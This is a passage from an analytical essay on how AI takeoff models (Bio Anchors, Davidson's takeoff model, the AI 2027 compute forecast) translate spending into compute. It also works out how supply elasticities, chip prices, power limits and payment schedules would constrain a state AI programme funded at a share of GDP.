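Smaller AI companies are already struggling to find compute, even without a state project. According to a SemiAnalysis figure cited in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in a year. Established providers now demand multi-year contracts and larger down payments, so some startups sign with providers that have poor security or weak infrastructure. One company that searches for spare capacity found AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Smaller companies would probably be the first to lose access if a government took a large share of the available compute.

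The loss would be greatest if the state took chips that serve paying customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on the compute that served those customers. Each dollar of compute supported nearly $7 of sales, and customers presumably valued the service at more than they paid. Taking research compute would do less immediate harm, but it would delay the companies' next models. Recommendation systems are less obviously important to the public, but Epoch AI thinks improvements to Meta's may bring in tens of billions of dollars a year.

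Private revenue also helps pay for the next generation of chips. If companies feared another takeover, or lost the sales that support their borrowing, they would order less. Suppose that pooling multiplied the largest project's compute by 4.5, but growth in the world's total fell from 2.5-fold to twofold a year. After three years, the project would still have 2.3 times as much compute as the leading developer would have had otherwise, but the world's total would be about half what it would have been. A government could try to prevent this by replacing the lost private orders with its own, but it would then have to pay for those chips.

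## How do takeoff models turn spending into compute?

Once a government has pooled the chips that already exist, its project can grow only as fast as the world's supply of compute, which takeoff models have to project. Some modellers start with money and convert it into FLOP at a price fixed in advance, while others start with the number of chips factories can make. This choice determines how much compute an extra trillion dollars of state spending would add in the model, even if the modeller never had a government budget in mind.

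### Bio Anchors and the fixed price

Davidson built his model on *Bio Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra used analogies with biological systems, such as the human brain, to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. She then projected when somebody could afford that many.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives Ajeya Cotra's projections, in which spending on the largest training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1 percent of US GDP, then grows by 3 percent a year. Price-performance also doubles every two and a half years until it nears a maximum, and better algorithms double the value of each FLOP every two to three years. These three quantities multiply, so their continuous growth rates add. (A continuous rate of 28 percent means growth by a factor of e^0.28, or 32 percent, in a year.) The total is about 84 percent until spending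 reaches 1 percent of GDP and 59 percent afterwards. At those rates, a tenfold increase in their product takes 2.7 years in the first period and 3.9 years in the second.

In this scheme, the compute that a dollar buys depends only on the year. The price falls on the same schedule whether a developer spends $10 million or $200 billion, so supply is in effect infinitely elastic. This assumption did little harm while training runs were cheap. Google's PaLM, one of the largest runs of 2022, cost about $10 million.

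Cotra's limit of 1% of US GDP, now about $320 billion, applies to a single training run. If one run can use at most a tenth of the computation the world's chips do in a year, as Davidson thinks, a run at that limit would require the world to spend around $3.2 trillion a year on compute. That is about three times what the world now spends on AI capital, and spending on that scale would move prices.

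Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than *Bio Anchors*. In his summary, published by Open Philanthropy, he attributes about two of those years to faster growth in the share of world output that goes into a training run, and about six to AI speeding up research and the economy before it can do all of them. The conversion of money into compute therefore affects his dates less than automation does.

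### What Davidson counts

Davidson published his Full Takeoff Model in 2023. Its central equation resembles Cotra's:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP/$ × $ on FLOP

Software here means the efficiency of training algorithms. If algorithms improve so that half the arithmetic gives the same result, effective compute doubles. Davidson then splits the last term in two:

$ on FLOP in the largest run = $ on FLOP globally × share of the world's FLOP used in that run

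He expects that after wake-up, buyers will pay almost any price, and the limit will be how fast the industry can design and make chips. He therefore treats "$ on FLOP globally" as the number of chips in the world and FLOP/$ as the computing power of one chip. He acknowledges that this ignores any rise in the price of a chip of given quality. In a footnote he accepts that large demand could push prices back up somewhat. He had not analysed by how much, but thought it would depend on how quickly production could expand.

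The dollar sign is misleading because the term counts chips, but counting them has the advantage that a price rise can't inflate the term. If buyers spend twice as much and factories deliver 10 percent more chips, the term should rise by 10 percent. Davidson needs no elasticity to make his projection, but it is only as good as his estimate of how fast factories can expand.

### How he reaches 22 percent

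He bases that estimate on four kinds of evidence and calls the numbers in this part of his report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". All the rates below are continuous.

| Evidence | Growth rate | Basis | Range Davidson draws from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6–18% | 6% in 2012–20, 18% in 2018–20 | 5–20%, which he leaves out of the average |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% | 14% in 2011–21, 29% in 2019–21 | 15–30% |
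| Wartime munitions output | 20–45% | countries in the Second World War, with the US as high as 80% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a fab | 14–35% | 2 to 5 years, taken as the time to double the number of fabs | 10–25% |

The midpoints of the last three ranges are 22.5, 25 and 17.5 percent, which average about 22 percent. At that rate the number of chips grows by a quarter each year and doubles in a little over three years. Davidson would be surprised if the true figure were below 10 or above 40 percent.

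Two of the rows measure revenue, which is price times quantity, so a shortage that raised prices would look like growth in output. Davidson noticed this, and points out that TSMC's capital spending grew 35 percent a year from 2018 to 2022, which suggests that the company was adding capacity as well as charging more. But its workforce grew only 8 percent a year, and he doubts that output could rise by 30 percent a year for long without faster hiring.

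For the fab row, he assumes that every existing fab can supply the expertise for another one while people train to staff it, an assumption he calls aggressive. He lowered the munitions figure because wartime governments refitted existing factories, and nobody can refit existing factories to make the most advanced chips.

Davidson also considered the market for AI chips, which was growing at about 30 percent a year. He gave it little weight because he thought AI chips were displacing other chips without adding much capacity. First on his list of open questions is how long it would take to double annual chip production if people were willing to spend trillions on expanding it. He suggested asking somebody at TSMC, Intel or Samsung.

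### The ceilings

In Davidson's model, the number of chips grows at this pace until the world spends 10 percent of its output (about $10 trillion when he wrote) on compute each year. He started from the roughly 60 percent of output that goes to wages, reasoning that AI that did the work of human brains might earn a similar share. He then cut the figure to 10 percent to allow for the other costs of running AI and for the possibility that compute earns less than workers do now.

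The *Takeoff speeds report* still uses an older figure of 30 percent in several places. It asks "Why 30%?" right after giving the 10 percent ceiling. In a footnote, it multiplies 30 percent by the tenth that one run can use to get 3 percent of world output for the largest run. Its ceiling on hardware research also assumes chip revenues heading towards $30 trillion. Anyone who takes a ceiling from the report should therefore check which version it comes from.

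| Ceiling, as a share of world output | With 30% | With 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 30% | 10% |
| Largest training run | 3% | 1% |
| Hardware research | 3% | 1% |

The last column matches the Open Philanthropy summary, which caps spending on the largest run and on hardware research at about 1 percent of world output each. Davidson's ceiling for one run is four times the 0.25 percent he attributes to *Bio Anchors*. A run at his ceiling would cost more than $1 trillion at today's prices, as much as the world now spends on AI capital in a year.

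Davidson's simulations rarely reach these ceilings, because AI usually becomes able to do all cognitive tasks first. The results depend mostly on growth rates, and chips are only one part of those. In a simplified version without automation, he assumes the largest training run needs 10,000 times more effective compute to get from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all. A larger share of the world's chips provides the first factor of ten. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from growth of about 0.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 2.5) a year, so the whole process takes about eight years.

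Changing only the growth in chips shows how much depends on the 22 percent. At 10 percent, the low end of what he thought plausible, the eight years become almost nine. At 40 percent they become a little over six. Better software and better chips keep adding compute even when factories expand slowly. (When he includes automation, his best guess for the whole period falls to about five years.)

### Research money and better chips

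In Davidson's model, spending also increases compute by funding research that improves each chip. He compared past growth in semiconductor research with past gains in price-performance, measured in FLOP/$. For graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, price-performance grew at 28 percent a year while cumulative research spending grew at 5.4 percent. The ratio of these rates is 5.2, so each doubling of cumulative research went with about five doublings of price-performance. For computer hardware, the ratio was 6.7 from 1970 to 2018 but 4.3 over the last ten years of that period, so he assumes that returns will keep falling as chips approach physical limits.

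After wake-up, he expects research spending to grow 17 percent a year. US defence research spending grew 15 percent a year in the 1950s and early 1960s, and space research spending grew 36 percent a year from a small base. More recently, Nvidia and ASML have raised their research budgets by 17 to 19 percent a year. Price-performance would then eventually grow 5.2 times as fast as research spending, or 88 percent a year, and double every nine months.

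The gain takes years to arrive because it depends on the accumulated total of research, and one year's budget adds little to that total. If annual spending suddenly starts to grow at 17 percent, the total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate above 10 percent. Davidson also includes a delay, averaging about a year, between a research result and chips that use it. For the first few years after wake-up, price-performance in his model doubles only about every three years. He worries that this is too slow, because he left out a possible jump in research budgets at the start.

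Goolsbee found that part of the increase in defence research spending went into higher pay, and a jump in budgets would have the same problem here. If higher pay absorbed a quarter of the growth in research spending, real research effort would grow at about 13 percent and price-performance would eventually grow at 66 percent, still doubling about once a year. Over the three or four years of a crash programme, the higher pay would make little difference to price-performance.

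### The AI 2027 forecast starts from factories

In his April 2025 forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean works in the opposite order, first projecting what factories can make and then calculating what it will cost.

He multiplies two growth factors to get about 2.25-fold growth a year in the computing power produced. The first is chip efficiency, measured as computing power per unit of silicon area, which he expects to improve 1.35-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend. The second is the area of AI chips that factories produce, which he expects to grow 1.65-fold a year. For the second factor, he assumes that capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory will double each year, faster than suppliers had announced, then divides by 1.2 because taller memory stacks and newer packaging are harder to make.

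| Dean's forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip area produced, in H100-sized chips | 3 million | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Computing power per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100e produced | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Total H100e by year end | 4 million | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
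| Cost of ownership per H100e | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Spending on AI data centres | $110 billion | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |

The cost per H100e falls 3.3-fold in four years, again 1.35-fold a year. Dean in effect assumes that competition or planning passes every efficiency gain on to buyers, and that a shortage of memory or packaging does not affect prices.

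The price of compute varies between companies even within a single year. He estimates that in 2024 Microsoft spent $39,000 on AI servers for each H100e it added, Meta $36,000 and Google only $22,000, because Google designs its own chips. A state project that had to buy from Nvidia would get little more than half as much compute for its money as Google did.

Dean's forecast has no input for a state budget. If a government doubled world spending in 2027, factories would still make 60 million H100e, and only the cost would change. *Bio Anchors* is at the opposite extreme, where doubling spending would buy twice the compute.

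### Making speed expensive

GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a standard approach from economics. Investment responds to the returns investors expect, and adjustment costs make fast expansion more expensive than slow expansion.

In the usual textbook version of adjustment costs, each unit of new equipment carries a surcharge proportional to the size of the purchase relative to the existing stock. If a buyer adding 25 percent to the stock in a year pays 12.5 percent more per unit, a buyer doubling the stock in a year pays 50 percent more. Spreading the same purchase over several years avoids most of the surcharge, so adjustment costs capture the fact that supply is more elastic over longer periods. The size of the surcharge on chips has to be estimated from evidence about the industry.

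### The forecasts against the record

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer of Davidson's work listed the lack of validation among its weaknesses. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following ten years, and picking out surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The reviewer also likened the exercise to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750. Nobody can yet test most of the model, but its assumptions about chips can be checked against several years of events.

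The extrapolations Davidson cited for the AI chip market were much too low. Under them, the market would grow from about $20 billion a year at the time to $300 billion by 2030. Buyers spent $196 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Another 63 percent rise, matching that year's, would take the market past $300 billion in 2026, four years early.

Drew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated for Davidson how much arithmetic the world's chips could do running nonstop for a year. He got about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for separate graphics processors, the category that includes AI chips, and about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for all chips, including those in phones. Davidson thought both estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. He expected the number of separate graphics processors to grow about fivefold by 2030, which would mean roughly 30 times as much compute if chips doubled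 in power every three years.

Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025. They could do 4 to 5 × 10²⁹ 16-bit FLOP in a year, which is 20 to 25 times Lohn's estimate for separate graphics processors and about twice his estimate for every chip in the world. AI chips alone had provided most of the expected growth with more than four years left.

Dean came much closer, partly because he wrote three years later. He forecast 11 million new H100e in 2025 and a total of 18 million by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates about 13 million and 20 million. If the number of new H100e grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it would reach about 32 million, 30 percent above his forecast.

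Dean expected spending of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capital spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion during 2026. On that estimate, spending exceeds Dean's 2026 forecast by about two thirds, compared with less than a third for compute. Higher memory prices could explain the gap, as could companies paying in 2026 for buildings that will hold 2027's chips. Dean's and Epoch's totals also may not cover the same things, because definitions vary a great deal in this field. For example, the market research firm IDC put AI infrastructure investment at $318 billion for what appears to be 2025 and expected it to pass $1 trillion by 2029, according to the newsletter *Weekly*.

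### Why AI chips grew faster than 22 percent

Davidson's 22 percent is how fast the world can expand total chip production. AI chips were a small part of that production in 2023, so their output could multiply while the total grew slowly. Dean estimated that they used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm production lines that year, and Epoch AI estimates that they used about 12 percent of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. If both are right, the AI share at least quadrupled in two years, which alone added about 70 percentage points a year to the continuous growth rate of AI chip production.

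Suppose total capacity grows by 25 percent a year, Davidson's rate, and all the new capacity goes to AI while other users keep what they have. How fast AI's capacity can grow then depends on its starting share of the total.

| AI's share of capacity at the start of the year | Growth in AI chips that year |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.3-fold |
| 12% | 3.1-fold |
| 25% | 2-fold |
| 50% | 1.5-fold |
| 100% | 1.25-fold |

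Other users have also given up some of their capacity, and some capacity was unused. According to Dean, reports at times put TSMC's lines at as little as 70 percent of capacity. A line running at that level can produce over 40 percent more without new capacity.

Davidson accounted for the switch from other chips to AI chips in a different term of his equation, the share of the world's compute that goes into the largest run, which he expected to grow at 75 percent a year. He didn't know how hard it would be for manufacturers to make the switch. Because the 22 percent doesn't include that switch, applying it alone to AI chips from today onward underestimates compute.

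By the same arithmetic, Davidson's 22 percent rate may fit better after 2027. Dean calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would take no more than about 40 percent of TSMC's advanced lines by 2027, so wafers would not be the constraint until then. Doubling four times from 3 percent gives 48 percent, or about 27 percent if total capacity grows by 15 percent a year, as he assumes. After 2027, he expects wafers to slow the growth in AI chip production from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year, which is also what Davidson's 22 percent comes to.

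Lithography gives a similar growth rate. Dylan Patel's count of existing EUV machines and ASML's delivery plans imply about 340 machines in place at the end of 2026 and 535 two years later, a continuous growth rate of 23 percent a year. Faster machines or an expansion at ASML beyond its present plans would raise that rate. Still, three estimates made by different methods in different years all give roughly a quarter more capacity each year once AI has used up the capacity that other products left.

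### If a surge mostly raises prices

Suppose a government's entry doubles world spending on AI hardware in a single year. The table gives the number of new chips in that year relative to a year without the programme. The last two rows use the constant-elasticity formula.

| Approach | New chips in that year | Price of a chip |
|---|---|---|
| *Bio Anchors* | 2 times | unchanged |
| Davidson, growth rate left at 22% | unchanged | not modelled |
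| AI 2027 | unchanged | 2 times |
| Supply elasticity of 0.5 | 1.26 times | 1.59 times |
| Supply elasticity of 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |

*Bio Anchors* changes most when prices respond to spending. At a supply elasticity of 0.5, assuming that ten times the spending buys ten times the compute overestimates compute by a factor of 4.6. At the growth rates in *Bio Anchors*, the largest run would take an extra 1.8 to 2.6 years to make up that factor, depending on whether spending has already reached its ceiling. With an elasticity of 3, the delay would be about a year or less. Even a large error in FLOP causes a fairly short delay because many other things grow at the same time.

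Davidson's growth phase would hardly change, because he already assumes that supply limits its speed. But his ceiling would change, because it limits spending rather than the number of chips. If the price of a chip of given quality had doubled by the time the world was spending 10 percent of its output on compute, the money would buy half as many chips as he projects. The number of chips would stop growing about three years earlier, and the largest training run would be half as big.

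Prices also matter in the link between compute and economic growth. In the Full Takeoff Model, the share of world output spent on the largest run rises at the rate the supply estimates allow, and the model adds growth in output to that rate. If automation lifts GDP growth from 3 to 7 percent, spending on the largest run grows 4 percentage points faster, and so does the number of chips, because the model counts dollars as chips. If the extra income raised only demand, a supply elasticity of 0.5 would turn those 4 points into about 1.3. The gap is small at first, but if GDP growth reached 20 percent, the model would add 17 points to a supply rate of 22 percent, compared with about 6 points at that elasticity.

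Davidson's assumption that the chip count follows GDP is defensible if automation spreads evenly, because fabs and EUV machines would then be built faster along with everything else. It is harder to defend if AI first transforms office work while Zeiss still polishes mirrors at the old speed. Output could then grow quickly with little help for chip factories, and buyers would spend the additional money competing for the same machines. Davidson does model bottlenecks from physical capital in research and in the wider economy, but they don't directly limit the chip count when it follows GDP.

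The AI 2027 forecast has the opposite weakness. Dean projects chip quantities without using spending, so price increases don't distort his numbers, but his forecast also can't account for higher prices increasing supply. If supply had an elasticity of 0.5 and a government doubled spending in 2027, his 60 million H100e would become about 76 million. His forecast would miss the extra 16 million, along with the effect of any purchase guarantees signed years earlier. The 2025 record suggests that this matters, because compute output exceeded his forecast even though he had assumed that memory and packaging would beat their suppliers' announced plans.

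## How should a ceiling set as a share of GDP be translated into compute?

A modeller who caps AI spending at 3 percent of GDP still has to decide whose spending the cap covers, when the money reaches suppliers, and how much more the suppliers can produce with it. The procedure below addresses these questions in order.

### The procedure

1. Subtract the spending that would happen anyway. Goldman Sachs puts this year's AI investment in the United States at $581 billion. If the ceiling is 3 percent of GDP for all American AI spending, or $915 billion, it leaves room for only $334 billion of new money. A ceiling on the state's own budget allows the full $915 billion.
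2. Spread the new money over the years in which the government pays it out.
3. Divide each year's money by the rise in price that it causes. To find the rise, divide total world spending with the programme by total spending without it, and raise the result to the power 1/(1+e), where e is the supply elasticity for that year. Then multiply by the share of the money that goes to hardware and by that year's expected price-performance.
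4. Cap the result at the number of chips that will have buildings and electricity.
5. Add the compute that the state takes over from existing owners, once.
6. Multiply by the share of the chips that one training run can use, by the length of the run and by utilisation.

Step 3 gives the state's own compute. To get the world's output of new compute, the modeller raises the same spending ratio to the power e/(1+e) instead.

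The years in step 3 start when suppliers begin to believe in the programme. That may be well after the announcement if they doubt that Congress will keep paying, or before the first payment if a contract guarantees their sales.

### Choosing the elasticities

The examples here use an elasticity of 0.2 for the first year, 1 for the second and third years, and 3 after that. The 2026 price data gave elasticities between 0.15 and 0.8 for spending that suppliers had not planned for, so 0.2 is near the pessimistic end. Some buyers face an even lower elasticity. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that long-term contracts lock up so much memory and processor capacity that more is "unavailable at any price". TSMC had turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more capacity, and customers had booked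 its 2 nm lines through 2028.

The middle value, 1, is Goolsbee's short-run estimate for capital goods. The highest, 3, is below Edgerton's estimates for heavy machinery in *Estimating Machinery Supply Elasticities Using Output Price Booms* (2011). Edgerton used the booms in houses, crops and oil in the 2000s, which raised demand for machines without changing the cost of making them. Purchases of construction machinery rose 44 percent above trend while prices rose about 5 percent. For mining machinery, the figures were 75 and 15 percent. He estimated supply elasticities of about 3 for farm machinery, 5 for mining machinery and at least 10 for construction machinery.

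Edgerton's booms began when machinery purchases were at a cyclical low, after the 2001 recession, so manufacturers probably had idle capacity. *Convex Supply Curves* (Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar, 2020) estimates how spare capacity affects supply in US industries, using data on factory utilization and changes in demand from foreign buyers, customer industries and exchange rates. Industries with a lot of spare capacity could raise output with almost no rise in price. The supply elasticity was about 3 for a typical industry and between 1.6 and 2.2 for those close to full capacity. For the same increase in demand, industries near full capacity raised prices six times as much as those with slack, and raised output half as much.

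Parts of the chip industry went from having spare capacity to running full during 2025. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity early that year and have run near or above planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has put off maintenance. Memory makers had cut investment in new factories in 2023 and 2024, and some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. A state programme would start from full factories and be far larger than the ordinary swings in demand that Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar studied, so their figures for nearly full industries are probably too high for a first year.

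### Three percent of GDP

Berg and Ho's dollar figures imply a US GDP of $30.5 trillion. The next two tables use that figure and three assumptions: existing world spending on AI capital is $1 trillion, other buyers keep their budgets fixed in dollars, and all the new money arrives in one year. The first table shows how much the world's output of new compute rises.

| State's added spending | One-to-one conversion | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 3 |
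|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of GDP ($244 billion) | 24% | 4% | 12% | 18% |
| 3% ($915 billion) | 92% | 11% | 38% | 63% |
| 5% ($1,525 billion) | 153% | 17% | 59% | 100% |

Converting 3 percent of GDP into compute one-to-one overstates the growth in world output by a factor of eight if the elasticity is 0.2. If the elasticity is 3, the overstatement is still nearly half.

The second table shows how much less compute the state gets than the same money would have bought at the old price.

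| State's added spending | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of GDP | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| 3% | 42% | 28% | 15% |
| 5% | 54% | 37% | 21% |

The state's share of the year's new chips equals its share of the money spent on them, whatever the elasticity of supply. A programme of 3 percent of GDP would therefore get 48 percent of the new chips.

The GDP figure is slightly out of date. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (US Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) reports that current-dollar GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in that quarter. With a GDP of $32 trillion, the 38 percent in the first table would become 40 percent.

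### Berg and Ho's estimate, redone

The same steps apply to the run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Berg and Ho calculated from three annual budgets at the Apollo level, 0.8 percent of GDP. The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation for 5 percent. It keeps their price-performance figures and treats the whole budget as new money, so step 1 subtracts nothing.

The other assumptions are illustrative. The government pays half of each budget in the year Congress grants it and half in the next. The elasticity of supply is 0.2 in the first year and 1 in the other two, and other buyers spend $1 trillion every year. As before, 65 percent of the money goes to hardware, chips take three months to install, and one training run uses half of them.

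| Training compute, in units of 10²⁸ FLOP | 0.8% of GDP | 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho's method | 11.8 | 74 |
| Half of each budget paid a year later | 10.4 | 65 |
| Higher prices | 9.3 | 41 |
| 65% of the money spent on hardware, not 80% | 7.6 | 33 |
| Only chips installed before the run starts | 5.7 | 25 |
| Only chips with power | 5.7 | 22 |
| Plus the five largest developers' chips | 10.0 | 26 |
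| Half of the chips in one run | 5.0 | 13 |

The smaller programme gets about 40 percent of the compute originally estimated, enough for a training run about 2,400 times the size of GPT-4's. Without the developers' chips, it would get a quarter of the estimate. Higher prices remove only a tenth of its compute, but they remove 37 percent from a programme at 5 percent of GDP, more than any other correction except the last.

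The larger programme costs 6.25 times as much and trains a model with 2.6 times the compute. Part of the gap between these ratios comes from pooling, which adds the same 4.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP to both programmes. Without pooling, the compute ratio is 3.8.

The power step depends on how many chips the programme adds to those private buyers would have installed. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the present market installs about 20 GW a year. By the middle of the third year, the 5 percent programme would have bought about 38 GW of chips. Private buyers would otherwise have taken 18 GW of these, and the state could presumably rent the buildings they had prepared. The other 20 GW would need new power. The table assumes that builders could open 15 GW beyond their existing plans, which leaves 5 GW of chips in storage. The Apollo-sized programme needs only about 4 GW of new power. Private companies also run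 into this limit. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because data-centre capacity it had ordered from other companies arrived late.

The payment schedule matters more than prices for the smaller programme. If the Treasury paid at roughly the Pentagon's speed, with 20 percent of each budget spent in the first year and 35 percent in the second, the chips installed in time would provide 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 5.7 × 10²⁸. A later start would raise the estimate, because Berg and Ho's prices date from mid-2025 and a dollar should buy 50 to 70 percent more compute in 2027. The developers would also have far more chips to pool than the 6.3 million H100e they had at the end of 2025, which is the number used here.

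### How the results move

The next table varies what other buyers spend and how they react, with added spending fixed at 3 percent of GDP and the elasticity of supply at 1. At that elasticity, price and output rise by the same percentage.

| Other buyers | Rise in price and in world output | Share of old buying power the state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $1 trillion, fixed | 38% | 72% |
| Spend $1.5 trillion, fixed | 27% | 79% |
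| Spend $2 trillion, fixed | 21% | 83% |
| Buy the same number of chips at any price | 58% | 63% |
| Cut purchases by 2% for each 1% rise in price | 30% | 77% |
| Raise their spending from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion because the state has entered | 55% | 64% |
| Cut their spending from $1 trillion to $500 billion | 19% | 84% |

The second and third rows assume that the market has already grown, and suppliers have built for it, before the state enters. Such a market is likely. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). These companies now account for about three quarters of world spending, so the total would be around $1.5 trillion. In a larger market, the state's spending raises prices less, but it also increases output by a smaller percentage. The additional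 output, valued at the old price, is about $400 billion a year whether other buyers spend $1 trillion or $2 trillion.

The last row shows a slump in which private spending halves. Bank of America expects the cloud companies' spending in 2027 to exceed the cash they bring in by about $163 billion, and Love and Soper (2026), in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, describe investors losing patience. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day after reporting its slowest growth in advertising sales for five quarters. In the slump, suppliers would be left with factories built for twice the demand. Output would fall by 29 percent without state spending, but with it would be 19 percent higher than today, and the state would lose only a sixth of its buying power. The loss might be even smaller, since Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar find evidence that prices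 hardly rise when factories are idle.

The worst case for a state is a race in which companies refuse to give up any chips. In the first year, at a supply elasticity of 0.2, the price of chips would rise to 3.35 times its old level. The state would get 30 percent of the compute it had expected, and world chip output would grow by 27 percent. A government would probably stop bidding at that price, since it could use priority orders instead.

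### Does supply catch up within a few years?

The procedure already accounts for supply becoming more elastic over time, but a short programme ends before that happens. A six-year programme that adds 3 percent of GDP every year would raise world output by about 46 percent on average, half the increase there would be if output rose in proportion to spending. If the elasticity of supply were about 5, Edgerton's average for all three kinds of machinery, the gain in the later years would be 72 percent.

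The current memory shortage offers a test. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports that DRAM contract prices rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 percent in the third. TrendForce expects the increases to shrink through 2027, to between zero and 5 percent in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). It expects prices to fall from the start of 2028, according to UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026). If that forecast is right, the shortage will have lasted a little over two years, which fits a sharp increase in elasticity around the third year.

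The forecast is weaker evidence about supply than it appears, because TrendForce expects demand to soften too. It cites weak sales of consumer electronics, smaller orders from Chinese cloud companies and possibly less lending by Nvidia to companies that rent out its chips. A state programme would replace much of that lost demand. A model with yearly steps should use annual average prices, which keep rising after quarterly increases nearly stop. If these forecasts are right, the average DRAM price in 2027 will be about one and a half times that of 2026.

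### Guaranteed orders

A state that promises to buy for many years may lower its own costs. *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes makers of generators, cooling systems and transformers that would not double their capacity, for fear of being left with too much, until cloud companies committed to many years of purchases. Edgerton cites earlier work by Shea which found that the prices of construction machinery and aircraft fell as demand rose. If a guarantee lasts longer than it takes to build a factory, a modeller could reasonably leave the price unchanged after the fifth year, or even let it fall.

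In the first years, contracts mostly decide who pays the higher price. Price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). North American cloud companies ordered more after signing such agreements, and their extra orders were the main reason prices rose in the third quarter. If contracts fixed the old price for half of all AI hardware and the state had no contract, an addition of 3 percent of GDP would raise the price of the rest by 47 percent instead of 38, at an elasticity of 1. World output would also rise by 47 percent, because suppliers respond to the price of the last unit they sell.

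Giving suppliers a full year's notice would also add little compute. For the 5 percent programme in the earlier table, it would raise the first year's elasticity from 0.2 to 1, and the state would get 21 percent more compute for its first payments. Those payments are small, so the chips ready for the training run would increase by only 4 percent. Notice of three years or more would help much more, because new factories would be opening as the money arrived.

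### AI that speeds up chip production

Takeoff models assume that AI will automate a growing share of work, and some of that work is in chip design, construction and factory operation. Epoch AI thinks robots might speed up construction and AI systems might improve project designs, though it calls this very speculative. It does not expect lead times to shrink enough to keep compute growth from slowing.

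The procedure represents faster building by shortening the periods for which each elasticity applies. If AI halved every lead time, the elasticity of supply would be 0.2 for the first six months, 1 for the next year, and 3 after that. The 5 percent programme would then have about 17 percent more compute installed before its training run, ignoring the power limit. The gain is modest because a surge of this size raises prices even when supply is elastic.

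The gain could be much larger from AI that raises output at any given price, for example by tuning a fab so that more chips work or by improving chip designs. These improvements would benefit private buyers as much as the state, so they belong in the forecast of what the industry would make anyway. Including them in the elasticity as well would count them twice.

### One elasticity or several?

A single elasticity can hide a bottleneck, because a working chip needs a processor, memory, packaging and power in fairly fixed proportions. Stanford MS&E 435, a course on the economics of AI, provides a calculator that sets growth in compute equal to that of the slowest-growing of four inputs: chips, memory, energy and networks. This is a good rule when the slowest input can't expand at all. When it can expand at a high price, the modeller needs a way to combine the inputs' elasticities.

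Suppose memory makes up 30 percent of a system's cost and has a supply elasticity of 0.2, while everything else has an elasticity of 3. The cost-weighted average is 2.2, which implies that adding 3 percent of GDP would raise output by 56 percent. But if every system needs the same amount of memory, output would rise by only 22 percent. The price of memory would rise 2.7-fold, and its share of the cost would grow from 30 to 52 percent.

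Averaging the inverses of the elasticities, weighted by cost, gives a much better answer. The inverse is the percentage by which price rises when output grows by 1 percent, which is 5 for memory and a third for everything else. The weighted average is 1.73, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6 and a 27 percent rise in output. The 27 percent figure is still a little too high, because memory's share of the cost grows as the surge proceeds.

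Cloud companies' spending seems to be changing in a similar way. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that their capital spending will rise by 50 percent in 2027 and that the share spent on memory, including flash storage chips, will rise from 47 to 68 percent. On those figures, spending on everything else would fall by about 9 percent. The 2026 share is well above SemiAnalysis's estimate of 30 percent, so the definitions may differ. But if even half of that shift occurs, converting capital spending into compute at a fixed rate would produce a large error.

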